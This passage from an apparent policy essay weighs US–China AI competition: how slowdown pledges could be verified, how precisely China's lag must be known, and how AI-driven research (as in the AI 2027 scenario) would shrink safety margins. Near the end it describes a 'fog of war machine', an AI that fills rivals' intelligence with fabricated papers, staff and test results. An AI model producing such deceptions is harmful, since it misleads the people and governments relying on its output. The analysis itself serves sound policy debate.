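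The doubts about verification seem partly justified. A limit on the number of chips in large data centres would be the easiest to check, since outsiders can already see most such sites. A promise not to let AI design its successors would be very hard to check without people inside the company. Amodei considers his embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. It is hard to imagine Beijing accepting American-approved evaluators at DeepSeek, or Washington accepting Chinese ones at OpenAI.

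The governments have instead agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which needs no verification. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) praised the White House for setting it up with China. He called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" and proposed American laws that included speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still wanted coordination with China, along with export controls.

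### When rough knowledge is enough

Most decisions that depend on how far China lags behind the United States would probably be the same whether the lag was four months or nine. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, suggests expecting any danger from the strongest American model to come from a Chinese one about six months later. A hospital or bank preparing for better hackers should start now even if that estimate is off by a few months. Officials can also decide how strictly to police chip smuggling without knowing the lag to the month. A three-year lag would matter, but the public tests already rule that out for released models.

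Rough knowledge may be enough for a slowdown. A government that believes its lead is between five and eleven months can plan on five. If the true figure is eleven, it will have missed some time it could have spent on safety work, but it won't have lost the lead. It could also slow down in stages and watch what Chinese companies release. On this view, the October vote in AI 2027 is unusual because the safety team wants almost as much time as the whole lead.

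This works while AI progresses at roughly its present speed, but it would work much less well if AI took over most AI research. In September 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. At that rate, an estimate off by one month would be off by more than four years of progress. A staged slowdown would also fail, because the rival could pull far ahead between releases. Amodei thinks AI has already begun to speed up its own development, so a margin that is comfortable in 2026 may soon be too small.

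AI may also improve intelligence work. A language model can translate and sort far more Chinese papers and job advertisements than the few American analysts who follow Chinese science could read, and software already searches satellite images for data centres. If the inspectors that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine became trustworthy, they could check what the chips are doing, which satellites can't see.

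But Hendrycks and colleagues also warn of a "fog of war machine", an AI that produces elaborate deceptions to hide a state's intentions or capabilities. It could easily fill the intelligence a rival collects with false papers, staff and test results. Better analysis would help most with material a developer has published or left visible, and least with a model it keeps to itself. The benefits would probably go mainly to the country with the stronger AI. The country that was behind would then be less sure than its rival of the size of the gap, and under a system of mutual sabotage it would also have more reason to attack.
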